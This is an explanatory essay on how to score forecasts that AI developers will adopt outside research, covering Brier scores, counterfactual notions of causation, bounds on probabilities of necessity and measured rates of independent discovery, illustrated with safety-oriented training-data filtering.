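# Scoring forecasts that research will be adopted when developers might have invented the same thing anyway

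## Why an adoption forecast is hard to check

An adoption forecast is a probability that a named kind of actor, such as an AI developer or a city government, will use a piece of research by a stated date. Funders make these forecasts when they choose between grants, and researchers make them when they choose between projects. Forecasts about AI developers are hard to check even after the date has passed, because developers employ their own researchers, who work on many of the same problems. A developer that uses a technique may have taken it from the research, thought of it independently, or picked it up from somebody else.

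People forecast uptake because much research is worth nothing until others use it. A technique for making AI models less dangerous protects nobody until someone who trains models applies it. The eventual benefit is very hard to measure, so forecasters use uptake in its place. FutureSearch, which sells a forecasting tool, calls uptake a "helpful proxy" for impact in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*.

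Adoption fails as a proxy for impact when the adopter would have done the same thing anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, argues this with a simple model. In the model, AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety work, and they do so until another dollar would earn more if spent on making their AI more capable. Commercially useful outside work then replaces work the company would have paid for itself, so its effect is roughly zero however widely the company uses it. The post acknowledges that the model is simplified and applies much less to work with little commercial value. A funder can doubt parts of the model and still want to know whether a developer was about to invent what it adopted.

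Some forecasters avoid the problem by predicting something easier to check. In 2025 the AI safety startup Geodesic set up prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, to help it pick projects from nine research proposals. The outcomes in its *AI Safety Research Futarchy* include a forum post with at least 50 upvotes, a preprint within nine months and ten citations within a year of the preprint. Geodesic did not claim that these were the best measures of research, and none of them shows that a developer used the result.

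Adoption can be easy to check under favourable conditions. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in which US city departments had tested new or reworded letters and emails. They counted a trial as adopted if the department had since used at least one of the versions it tested. They contacted every department, got an answer for all 73 trials, and found that cities had adopted 27% of them. The 118 forecasters they surveyed came close, predicting 32% on average, but underestimated how much adoption depended on whether a letter already existed. The forecasters expected cities to adopt 41% of the trials that altered an existing letter and 30% of those that introduced a new one, but the true figures were 67% and 12%.

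Nobody in that study had to ask where a city got the idea, because the department had helped design the letter and had run the trial. An AI developer that comes across an outside paper has no such arrangement with the researchers who wrote it and no duty to answer their questions.

### How forecasters keep score

Whoever writes a forecast question also writes its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding between yes and no. After the deadline, a resolver applies those rules and records a verdict, which may differ from what really happened. Settling the question this way is called resolution. (Statisticians also use "resolution" in an unrelated sense, for how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't.)

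The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the answer is yes and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if the answer is no. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score for weather forecasts. The original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

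Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes 60% and reports a probability q, the expected score is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.24. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.33, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25.

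Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events forecast with 65% to 75% confidence should come true 65% to 75% of the time, according to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto's 2022 review of grant forecasts at the funder Open Philanthropy. A single forecast therefore can't be well or badly calibrated. Calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In Prieto's example, a person who gives every randomly chosen stock a 50% chance of rising, in a market that is flat overall, is perfectly calibrated but makes no money.

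All of this arithmetic starts from a 1 or a 0 that somebody else supplies. For rain, that is rarely a problem.

### One model report, four histories

In an imaginary case, a nonprofit publishes a paper in January 2026 on a method for screening training data, the text from which an AI model learns. Before training, a classifier, often a small model trained to recognise harmful material, scores every document. The developer discards those that score above a threshold, so that the new model is not trained on, for instance, instructions for making a chemical weapon. A forecaster gives a 60% probability that at least one of five named developers will use the nonprofit's method because of the paper by the end of 2027. In March 2027, one of the five describes a similar screen in a report on its new model and cites a different paper.

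At least four histories could lie behind that report.

- The developer copied the method without credit. Its engineers read the nonprofit's paper in the spring of 2026 and rebuilt the screen from it. They cited only an older paper, the one that had introduced their classifier.
- The developer invented the screen independently. Its engineers never saw the nonprofit's paper. They started from the older work that they cite and arrived at much the same design.
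- The screen was already under way and the paper sped it up. The team had begun in late 2025 from the work it cites, and alone it would have finished in September 2027. The nonprofit's paper spared it some failed experiments, and it finished in time for the March report.
- The developer learned the method from a third party. Another research group read the nonprofit's paper and published a variation on it in the summer of 2026. The developer's engineers worked from the variation, and that is the paper they cite. They may never have heard of the nonprofit.

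Suppose also that, without the nonprofit's paper, the developer would have had no such screen before 2028 in either the copying history or the third-party history. Three reasonable questions then have three different sets of answers. The table gives each answer and the resulting Brier score for the 60% forecast.

| History | Is a similar screen in use by the end of 2027? | Did the paper play a part? | Without the paper, would the screen have missed the deadline? |
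|---|---|---|---|
| Copied without credit | Yes (0.16) | Yes (0.16) | Yes (0.16) |
| Invented independently | Yes (0.16) | No (0.36) | No (0.36) |
| Under way, then sped up | Yes (0.16) | Yes (0.16) | No (0.36) |
| Learned from a third party | Yes (0.16) | Yes, indirectly (0.16) | Yes (0.16) |

If a developer uses the screen, the answer to "Was it adopted?" is yes, wherever the idea came from. The answer to "Did the research cause it?" is no if the developer invented the screen independently, but if the paper only made adoption happen sooner, the answer depends on what "cause" means. The forecaster's question included the words "because of the paper", so adoption alone isn't enough for a yes. The wording leaves open whether the paper must have been necessary for adoption or need only have brought it forward.

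The choice can also reverse a comparison between forecasters. If a rival had said 30%, the rival would score 0.49 on a yes and 0.09 on a no. The first forecaster would therefore look much better after a yes, but the rival would look better after a no. A funder's decision about whose advice to take next year could depend on one resolver's reading.

The resolver reads the same model report in all four histories. A resolver who judges by resemblance will record yes every time, and one who judges by citations will record no every time. Both policies take little effort and are consistent, but a resolver can't use either to distinguish the histories.

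Real events come close to this. Most frontier developers already use some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). In August 2025 a team from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford released *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models from scratch on data without biological-threat material and found that the models lacked the dangerous knowledge and lost no unrelated ability that the team could detect. Eleven days later, researchers at the developer Anthropic released *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which reported a similar experiment with a similar result and described *Deep Ignorance* as concurrent work. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that both teams had "arrived at the same broad conclusion" by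 different methods.

The dates support them, since eleven days is very little time to build a classifier, train pairs of models from scratch and write up the comparison. An early draft or a conversation could still have passed on the idea sooner. In the imaginary case the gap is fourteen months, so the dates don't help show whether the idea was borrowed.

### Vague questions, misleading evidence and few cases

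The forecaster's difficulty with the March 2027 report is really three difficulties, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

The question may be vague about what counts as "use", "method" or "because of". If the nonprofit's method scores whole documents and the developer's screen scores single tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), has the developer used the method? Does an experiment count, or only a model that customers can buy? Chen and colleagues wrote about experiments with filtering but did not announce that a product had gone through the filter. Even with every email the developer ever sent, a resolver might be unable to answer, because the answers depend on what the question's terms mean. Only the person who wrote the question can settle that, preferably before anyone makes a forecast.

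Even when the question is precise, the resolver depends on what the developer discloses, which may be very little. In the model card for its open-weight models, *gpt-oss*, OpenAI says in a single sentence that it filtered the training data for harmful content by reusing filters from GPT-4o, a model it had released in 2024. This shows that the filters are older than the outside paper of August 2025, but not whose ideas went into them. Such thin evidence can also bias the verdicts. A resolver who requires a citation will repeatedly miss uncredited copying, while one who accepts resemblance will repeatedly credit papers that nobody at the developer read. Averaging over more forecasts does not remove this bias. Forecasters may also adapt to it, because a proper scoring rule rewards honest beliefs about the verdict, so a forecaster who expects the resolver to count citations does best by predicting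 citations.

Adoption forecasts also produce few results to check. The imaginary forecast takes up to two years to produce one verdict, and DellaVigna and colleagues, who spent a year contacting cities about their 73 trials, remark that datasets tracking adoption are rare. An individual forecaster may have only a handful of results to learn from. Suppose a forecaster has made five unrelated forecasts, all at 60%, and the true chance was 60% each time. The expected number of yes verdicts is three, but exactly three will turn up only about 35% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually look a little off. Gneiting and Raftery point out that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations, and two forecasters who follow different papers and developers may have faced questions of very different difficulty. Each doubtful verdict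 also matters more when there are so few results. If one of the five is the March 2027 report, the resolver's choice between yes and no changes the forecaster's share of yes verdicts by 20 percentage points.

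## What it means to say the research caused the adoption

The forecaster in the imaginary case predicted that a developer would use the nonprofit's method "because of the paper". A question writer could mean any of three things by that phrase.

- *But-for influence*: without the research, the adoption would not have happened by the deadline.
- *Acceleration*: without the research, the adoption would have happened later than it did, or never.
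- *Contribution*: the adopter, or somebody the adopter learned from, used the research on the way to adoption, whether or not anyone needed it.

But-for influence and acceleration are both comparisons of dates. Let T₁ be the date of the actual adoption, T₀ the date on which it would have happened without the research (possibly never), and D the deadline. But-for influence means that T₁ ≤ D < T₀, and acceleration means that T₁ < T₀. Every case of but-for influence is therefore also a case of acceleration. But the reverse is not true, because a paper can speed up an adoption that would have met the deadline anyway. Contribution depends on how the adoption came about, so it can't be determined from these dates alone.

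| History | But-for influence by the end of 2027? | Acceleration? | Contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied without credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented independently | No | No | No |
| Under way, then sped up | No | Yes, by about six months | Yes |
| Learned from a third party | Yes | Yes | Yes, indirectly |

The targets give different answers only for the project that was already under way, where the but-for answer depends on the deadline. The project finished in March and would have finished in September without the paper, so with a deadline of June 2027 the answer would have been yes, even though changing the deadline would have changed nothing at the developer.

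In a similar puzzle from philosophy, heavy rain in April keeps a forest too wet to burn in May's storms, and lightning sets it alight in June. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, conclude that the rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but did not cause the fire. In the same way, the nonprofit's paper caused a screen to exist in March rather than September, but did not cause one to exist in 2027.

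### When a substitute was coming

Acceleration and contribution give the same answer in all four histories, but they would differ if the copying history changed slightly. Suppose that in the summer of 2026 an unconnected group publishes an equally good method. The developer's engineers ignore it because they have already built a prototype from the nonprofit's paper. Without that paper, they would have used the new method and started training the model on the same day. The nonprofit's paper contributed because the engineers used it, but it didn't change the date, so there was neither acceleration nor but-for influence.

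Philosophers call this preemption, which means that one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000) discusses the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was good too, so without Suzy's throw, his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

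The but-for test is standard in law, as Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, but it gives the wrong answer here. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the throw fails the test, yet nearly everyone would say that she broke it. Halpern and Pearl make the same point with two fires advancing on a house. If one fire burns the house down first, many juries would call that fire the cause of the damage, even if the other would certainly have destroyed the house.

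People who say that the research mattered are usually describing what the engineers did. The but-for test also depends on what else was available, so the research can fail the test because a substitute existed, even if the engineers did exactly the same things. A distant deadline has the same effect. Lewis points out that the outlaw Ned Kelly, who died by hanging, would have died sooner or later anyway. Similarly, few papers would pass a but-for test if the question allowed fifty years for adoption.

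Lewis answers that without the hanging, Kelly would have died a different death. He thinks there is no determinate answer to how much delay makes an event a different one. A forecast question's deadline sets a cutoff, but the question writer may have picked the end of 2027 only because it was a round date.

To get around this, the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that an effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, the effect would have happened later or not at all. Lewis discusses the proposal in the same article. Paul's idea, called acceleration, gives the right answer about Suzy, because her throw broke the bottle slightly sooner.

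If any change in timing counts as causation, trivial causes count too. *Postscripts to "Causation"* (Lewis, 1986) describes a man who eats a large dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison and delays his death slightly, but nobody would ordinarily call it a cause of the death. A paper that saved an engineer one afternoon is similarly trivial, so a question about acceleration needs a minimum speed-up, such as three months.

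Testing for acceleration also misses some real causes. Halpern and Pearl imagine that Joe could not drink his cocktail on Tuesday night because the bottle was broken. Suzy's throw caused him to go without, even though Billy would otherwise have broken the bottle and Joe would have gone without at exactly the same time. Similarly, if training starts on a fixed date, the nonprofit's paper can cause the adoption without making it happen any earlier.

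### Tracing the route

A test of contribution should ignore substitutes that nobody used. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, suggested tracing a chain of events in which each would not have happened without the one before. In the changed copying history, the engineers would not have had their prototype in June without the nonprofit's paper. Suppose training began in November, and by October it was too late to build a screen from the other group's method. Then if the prototype had failed in October, there would have been no screen. The chain therefore runs from the paper to the prototype to the screen, even though the screen would have existed without the paper.

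The chain breaks down if the backup stays ready until the last moment. If a second team at the developer had finished its own screen and could have switched it on the day training began, the final screen wouldn't depend on the prototype either. Lewis called cases like this late preemption and found them harder to handle.

Halpern's 2015 definition deals with them by keeping some facts as they actually were. In the bottle example, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. At the developer, nobody switched on the second team's screen. If that fact stays fixed and the paper is removed, the model trains on unscreened data, so the paper counts as a cause. The second team's work does not count as a cause, because removing it would not change the outcome.

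The resolver still has to know which route the developer took. Halpern and Pearl argue that a claim of preemption needs some fact that would differ between the two routes. If two people fired at a victim from opposite sides, the side on which the bullet entered shows whose shot killed. Similarly, a peculiar mistake in the nonprofit's word list could show that the developer used the list, if the same mistake turned up in the developer's screen. If both routes would leave identical traces, the resolver can't tell which one the developer took, even with a perfect definition of contribution.

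### When two sources were each enough

In overdetermination, two sufficient causes both operate and neither takes effect first. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists drop matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match would have burned down the whole forest. At the developer, one team might recommend a screen based on the nonprofit's paper while another recommends the same screen based on its own earlier work. If they speak at the same meeting and either recommendation would have been enough, the paper fails the but-for test because the developer would have adopted the screen without it. The in-house work fails for the same reason, so the adoption has no individual cause under this test.

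Intuition is less helpful here than it was with Suzy and Billy. Lewis set such cases aside in 1973 because he had no firm opinions about them, and later wrote that "both or neither" must count as causes. Halpern and Pearl count each match as a cause. Under Halpern's later definition, each match is only part of a cause, since preventing the fire would require removing both. But if the description of the case includes the mechanism, such as whether the fire started from one match or from both, each match is a cause by itself under that definition too.

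*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several other recent definitions, including some that define a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that is enough for the outcome. The nonprofit's paper would count as a cause under those definitions, because the paper and a management willing to act on one recommendation were enough together, and management's willingness alone was not. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and settles for showing that a definition is useful. A forecast question that uses contribution as defined above resolves yes, because one of the two teams used the paper.

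### How likely it is that the research was needed

A resolver who chooses but-for influence has to estimate the probability that the adoption would not have happened without the research, given that the research was available and the adoption happened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl called this the *probability of necessity*. Nobody can observe it, but Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much can be learned about it from adoption rates.

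Let *a* be the share of developers that adopt by the deadline if they are exposed to the research, and *b* the share that adopt if they are not. Tian and Pearl's result assumes that exposure is unconfounded, meaning that exposed and unexposed developers would have behaved alike under the same conditions, as if a coin had decided who saw the paper. The probability of necessity then lies between

max(0, (*a* − *b*)/*a*) and min(1, (1 − *b*)/*a*).

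With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, the lower limit is 0.2/0.7, or 29%, and the upper limit is 0.5/0.7, or 71%.

Of 100 exposed developers, 70 adopt. Without the research, 50 of the same 100 would have adopted. The limits arise because we can't tell from the rates which 50. If all 50 are among the 70 adopters, only 20 adopters needed the research. If the 50 include all 30 developers who did not adopt, only 20 of the adopters would have adopted anyway, and the other 50 needed the research.

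| What the developer would do | Fewest needed the research | Most needed the research |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt only with the research | 20 | 50 |
| Adopt either way | 50 | 20 |
| Adopt only without the research | 0 | 30 |
| Adopt in neither case | 30 | 0 |

Both columns give 70 adopters with the research and 50 without it, so no amount of data on the two rates could distinguish them. The rates therefore can't tell us whether a particular adopter probably needed the research, because the share of adopters who needed it is 29% in one column and 71% in the other.

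The range is more useful when few developers would adopt without the research. If *b* is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the limits are 86% and 100%. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. That rule is cautious because the lower limit is above 50% whenever *a* is more than twice *b*. The limits therefore depend heavily on *b*, which depends on how often developers invent such things independently.

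### Assumptions that narrow the range

Under a common assumption called *monotonicity*, the research never prevents an adoption that would otherwise have happened. This rules out the 30 developers in the table that would adopt only without the research, so the probability of necessity is exactly the lower limit of the range, 29%. The assumption therefore gives the research the least influence that the rates allow, even though it sounds harmless.

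Monotonicity is believable for a paper that reports an inexpensive method that works and does not disrupt the developer's other projects. It is doubtful if the paper also reports a serious drawback, such as damage to the model's general abilities, because a developer might then drop a screen that it was already building. A promising paper can also prevent adoption if engineers switch to its better design from a dull one that they would have finished on time, and then miss the deadline. Finding that *a* is larger than *b* does not show that monotonicity holds, since the research could help many developers and hinder a few.

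The assumption that exposure is unconfounded is harder to defend, because developers choose what to read. Those that read a paper on screening data were probably already interested in screening data. Suppose that 70% of readers and 50% of non-readers adopt, but that 60% of readers would have adopted without the paper. Under monotonicity, the true probability of necessity is 0.1/0.7, or 14%, while comparing readers with non-readers gives 0.2/0.7, or 29%.

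Confounding can also hide influence. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 not given it, which suggests a 12.5% chance that a given death among those who took the drug would not have happened without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. Together, the two sets of figures imply that every patient who chose the drug and died would have lived without it, because the patients who would have died without the drug had all avoided it.

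The court in that example had evidence from an experiment. A comparable experiment on adoption would have to keep a paper away from randomly chosen developers. Without such an experiment, and without assuming that exposure is unconfounded, Tian and Pearl's limits are 0% and 100%.

Knowing more about the adopter can narrow the limits on the probability of necessity a great deal. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from measured characteristics, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of what causes what. Suppose half of all developers have a team working on training data. All of these developers adopt with the research, and 90% adopt without it. Among the other half, 40% adopt with the research and 10% without it. The overall rates are still 70% and 50%, but the probability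 of necessity is exactly 10% for an adopter with such a team and between 75% and 100% for one without.

Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, studies how to estimate what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment, using what did happen to them. The method assumes that treatment is as good as random among individuals with the same recorded characteristics, and that each kind of individual had some chance of receiving either treatment. The researcher must also assume exactly how the two possible outcomes are related, which Bodik does by specifying a correlation and a shape for their joint distribution.

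Data cannot establish that last assumption, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same individual. Bodik proves that two different relationships can produce identical data but imply different answers. In simulations, assuming a badly wrong correlation caused an error that larger samples did not remove. Bodik therefore recommends trying a range of plausible correlations and reporting how the answer changes.

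Because adoption is a yes-or-no outcome, the probability of necessity depends only on the two adoption rates and the correlation between adopting with the research and adopting without it. If the rates are 70% with the research and 50% without it, a correlation of zero gives a probability of necessity of 50%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 34%, and the highest possible correlation, about 0.65, gives 29%, the same answer as assuming monotonicity. A positive correlation is plausible, since a developer with a large data team is more likely to build a screen whether or not it reads the paper. Ruling out a negative correlation narrows the range from 29–71% to 29–50%.

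A resolver often has only one adoption to judge and no reliable rates, and so must reason as historians do. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, advises historians to imagine a small change, predict only the short term, and allow for people acting in ways that return history to its original course. For the nonprofit's paper, this means imagining the same field without the paper, then asking what the developer would have done by the end of 2027, including whether it would have hired someone to solve the problem.

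Levy also warns that people who know how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along. A screen that already exists can look like something any competent team would have built, so a resolver may be too quick to decide that the developer didn't need the paper.

### Which target suits which user

A funder wants to know what difference its money makes, and but-for influence comes closest to measuring that. The deadline should then be a date that matters to the funder, such as the start of training for a particular model. If every month of earlier use is valuable, acceleration is the better target. Either way, the funder must also ask whether the nonprofit would have written the paper with someone else's money, because an adoption can depend on the research without depending on the grant.

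Acceleration is usually more informative than a but-for question for a researcher choosing between projects. In a crowded field, most results will arrive eventually, so the answer to a but-for question with a distant deadline would be no for nearly every project. An estimate of the time saved can still distinguish a project that brings a method forward by a month from one that brings it forward by three years.

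Someone assigning credit should ask whether the research contributed to the adoption. The engineers used the method that the nonprofit's authors wrote, and an unused paper from another group does not change that. But a paper that supplied the whole design and a paper that supplied one setting both count as contributing, so dividing credit between them requires a further judgement about how much each supplied.

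## How often someone else would have invented it

But-for influence and acceleration both depend on when the technique would have arrived without the research. Before reading citations or interviewing engineers, a resolver therefore needs to estimate the probability that someone else would have invented it in time. Published measurements of how often researchers duplicate each other's work range from about 0.02% to more than 5%, but they count such different things that averaging them would be meaningless.

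### Lists of duplicated discoveries

Sociologists began by listing similar discoveries that scientists had made independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in 1922. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called these "multiples" and included rediscoveries made years later by people who had never heard of the first discovery. Many who noticed such cases concluded that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at the problem. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle, and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining.

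The lists show that duplication happens. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they can't show how often, because nobody who compiled them also counted the discoveries made only once. INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics also attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about what makes two discoveries the same.

### Measured rates

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and published the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). Of those who replied, 63% said that another scientist had beaten them to a discovery at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them on their current work. The second figure is more useful for estimating the risk to a single project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project and doubles this figure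 to about 2.5% per project.

The best measurement comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these deposits to find teams that had solved the same or a very similar protein without seeing each other's structures. They counted a team as scooped if a rival's structure became public between the deposit and release of the team's own. This happened to 2.9% of projects between 1999 and 2017. About 5% of projects either were scooped or scooped another team.

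The confidential deposits rule out copying from the published structure, which a survey can't do. But they reveal only races that both teams had nearly finished. Most deposits also record when the team collected its X-ray data, so Hill and Stein could look for teams that had collected data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. They found 1,778 of these earlier scoops, against 979 late ones with comparable records. If that ratio held across the field, rivals would have scooped roughly 8% of projects, not counting teams that gave up before depositing anything.

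Other methods give much lower figures. Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* automatically identifies simultaneous discoveries by finding pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. The method found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers, which would be a rate of less than 0.04%. Clancy warns against treating this as the rate of simultaneous discovery, because the method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available.

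The lowest estimate comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two groups applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications, and finds a duplication rate of only 0.02% even if every decision involved a real duplicate. Clancy also uses applications rejected for lack of novelty to estimate that later applicants reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions over a decade, though some of those applicants may have been copying.

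These figures differ largely because they use different criteria for counting duplication. Two protein teams were counted if they finished within a few months of each other. A patent interference required two applications and a formal decision, and many duplicated inventions would never reach that stage. Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves whether somebody had beaten them, and may have included work that overlapped only in part.

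All of these methods also miss people who would have made the discovery later but stopped when they saw it in print. Those people matter to a resolver because they would have carried on without the research.

During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), whose study Clancy describes, compared paper titles from the two sides and found that the titles grew less alike each year. If scientists had mostly been rediscovering what the other side already knew, the titles should have stayed similar.

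In another example from the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. These episodes suggest that a useful result can go decades without being discovered a second time. They are weaker evidence about the most important results, which may have crossed the border or been found on both sides.

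### Why important ideas have more rivals

In *Race to the Bottom* (2024), the economists Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only facts available before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. More than 10% of the structures with the highest predicted citations were in a race, compared with less than 6% of those with the lowest. Their explanation is that scientists can see which projects will bring the most recognition, so more teams start them.

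Adding teams shortens the wait for an invention even if no team works any faster. Suppose ten teams work independently, and each has a constant chance of success at any moment and would take ten years on average. The average wait for the first success is then one year.

Whether someone else would have invented an idea depends on how promising it looked beforehand. Clancy thinks discoveries are most likely to lack a second discoverer when their importance became obvious only afterwards, because few people were trying to make them. If developers adopted an odd technique that nobody had expected to work, its popularity now would be a poor guide to how many other people had been trying to invent it.

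Researchers may overestimate their competition. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. On average, the respondents put the chance that a rival would scoop it before publication at 27%. The measured rate was 2.9% overall and 8.1% in a subsample chosen to resemble the project in the question, where at least one of the racing teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. The respondents may have been counting broader kinds of overlap than work on the same protein. Even so, if a resolver asks experts whether someone else would have had the idea, some will probably say yes too readily.

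### Do breakthroughs come in multiples?

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, argue that breakthroughs typically have several discoverers. If so, a resolver could assume that almost any important technique would have arrived anyway. Their evidence depends on the disruption index, which uses citations to measure whether a paper replaced the work it built on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

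Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later authors cite the paper but not the work it builds on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those with the same most-cited reference as multiples. They reason that if two papers each replaced the same older work, they must do the same job.

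Highly disruptive papers shared a field label with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% expected by chance. This shows at most that the papers are about similar things, because fields such as molecular biology are very broad. Li and colleagues do not describe any test of whether the second team knew about the first team's work. One of their examples is the 1953 DNA papers by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling, which both replaced an incorrect three-stranded model. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model, so the two papers were not independent.

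The distribution of the multiples also doesn't show whether the discoveries were independent. If discoveries occurred independently and at the same steady rate for every problem, the number of discoverers per problem would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are rare. Li and colleagues found a long tail of large groups, which could have arisen either because popular problems attracted many separate teams or because some papers inspired others.

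The index can also miss independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that when two papers report the same discovery, a single citation from one to the other can sharply lower the citing paper's score. Peter Higgs and the team of François Englert and Robert Brout separately explained in 1964 how particles can have mass. Higgs cited the other paper, so anyone who later cited both appeared to be relying on Higgs's references. That one citation lowered the score of Higgs's paper from 0.28 to −0.27, which would put it below a breakthrough cutoff of 0.2.

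Kim and colleagues built an alternative citation measure that represents each physics paper by the later work that draws on it, then looked for papers from the same year with the most similar representations. Of the 80 highly cited candidates they checked by hand, 34 were independent discoveries, judging by what the authors acknowledged. In 30 others, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, and 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. So even a better citation measure only finds candidates, and somebody still has to check whether the teams worked independently.

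### From a waiting time to a deadline

To use any of these rates, a resolver must convert them into the chance that a rival would have arrived before the deadline. The simplest assumption is that a rival is equally likely to succeed in every month, given that none has succeeded yet. If the mean wait is m, the chance that a rival arrives within a time T is

1 − exp(−T/m).

Hill and Stein note that many economic models of research races make the same assumption. It is called memoryless because having already waited a year doesn't change how much longer the wait is likely to be.

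Suppose the developer in the imaginary case adopted the nonprofit's screen at the end of April 2026, 20 months before the deadline. Suppose also that an equivalent screen from anyone else, including the developer's own staff, would have taken another 12 months on average, and that the developer would have used it immediately. The chance that it would have arrived before the deadline is 1 − exp(−20/12), or 81%. The answer to the but-for question is therefore probably no, even though the paper brought the screen forward by a year on average.

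In the 81% of cases where a but-for resolver would record no influence, the paper still saves an average of 7.3 months. In the other 19%, it saves an average of 32 months. The first group therefore accounts for about half of all the time saved.

The next table shows how much the deadline and the mean wait matter. A mean wait of 9.5 years corresponds to a 10% chance per year, the rate Clancy uses as an example for important papers. A mean wait of 39.5 years corresponds to 2.5% per year, roughly the rate for ordinary papers if a project takes a year.

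| Mean wait for a rival | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 20 months | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 39% | 63% | 81% | 99% |
| 9.5 years | 5% | 10% | 16% | 41% |
| 39.5 years | 1% | 2.5% | 4% | 12% |

With a mean wait of 12 months, but-for influence is more likely than not if the deadline is six months after adoption, and less likely than not if it is a year after. The chances are even at 8.3 months.

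Adoption time matters too. If the developer would have needed six months to test and install a rival's screen, the rival would have had only 14 months to produce it, and the 81% would fall to 69%.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Clancy notes that a missing discovery might become easier to make as related knowledge grows, or less likely to be made as researchers move on to other things. The formula is also wrong for a project known to be well under way. If a developer's own team was due to finish in September, the resolver should use that date and allow for delays.

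### An AI example, and how broadly to define the technique

The two data-filtering experiments of August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's, came out eleven days apart. The chance of a gap that short would have been less than 0.1% if the mean wait for a second team was 39.5 years, and 3% if it was 12 months. If the teams worked independently, the gap is therefore evidence for the shorter wait, which makes it nearly 40 times as likely.

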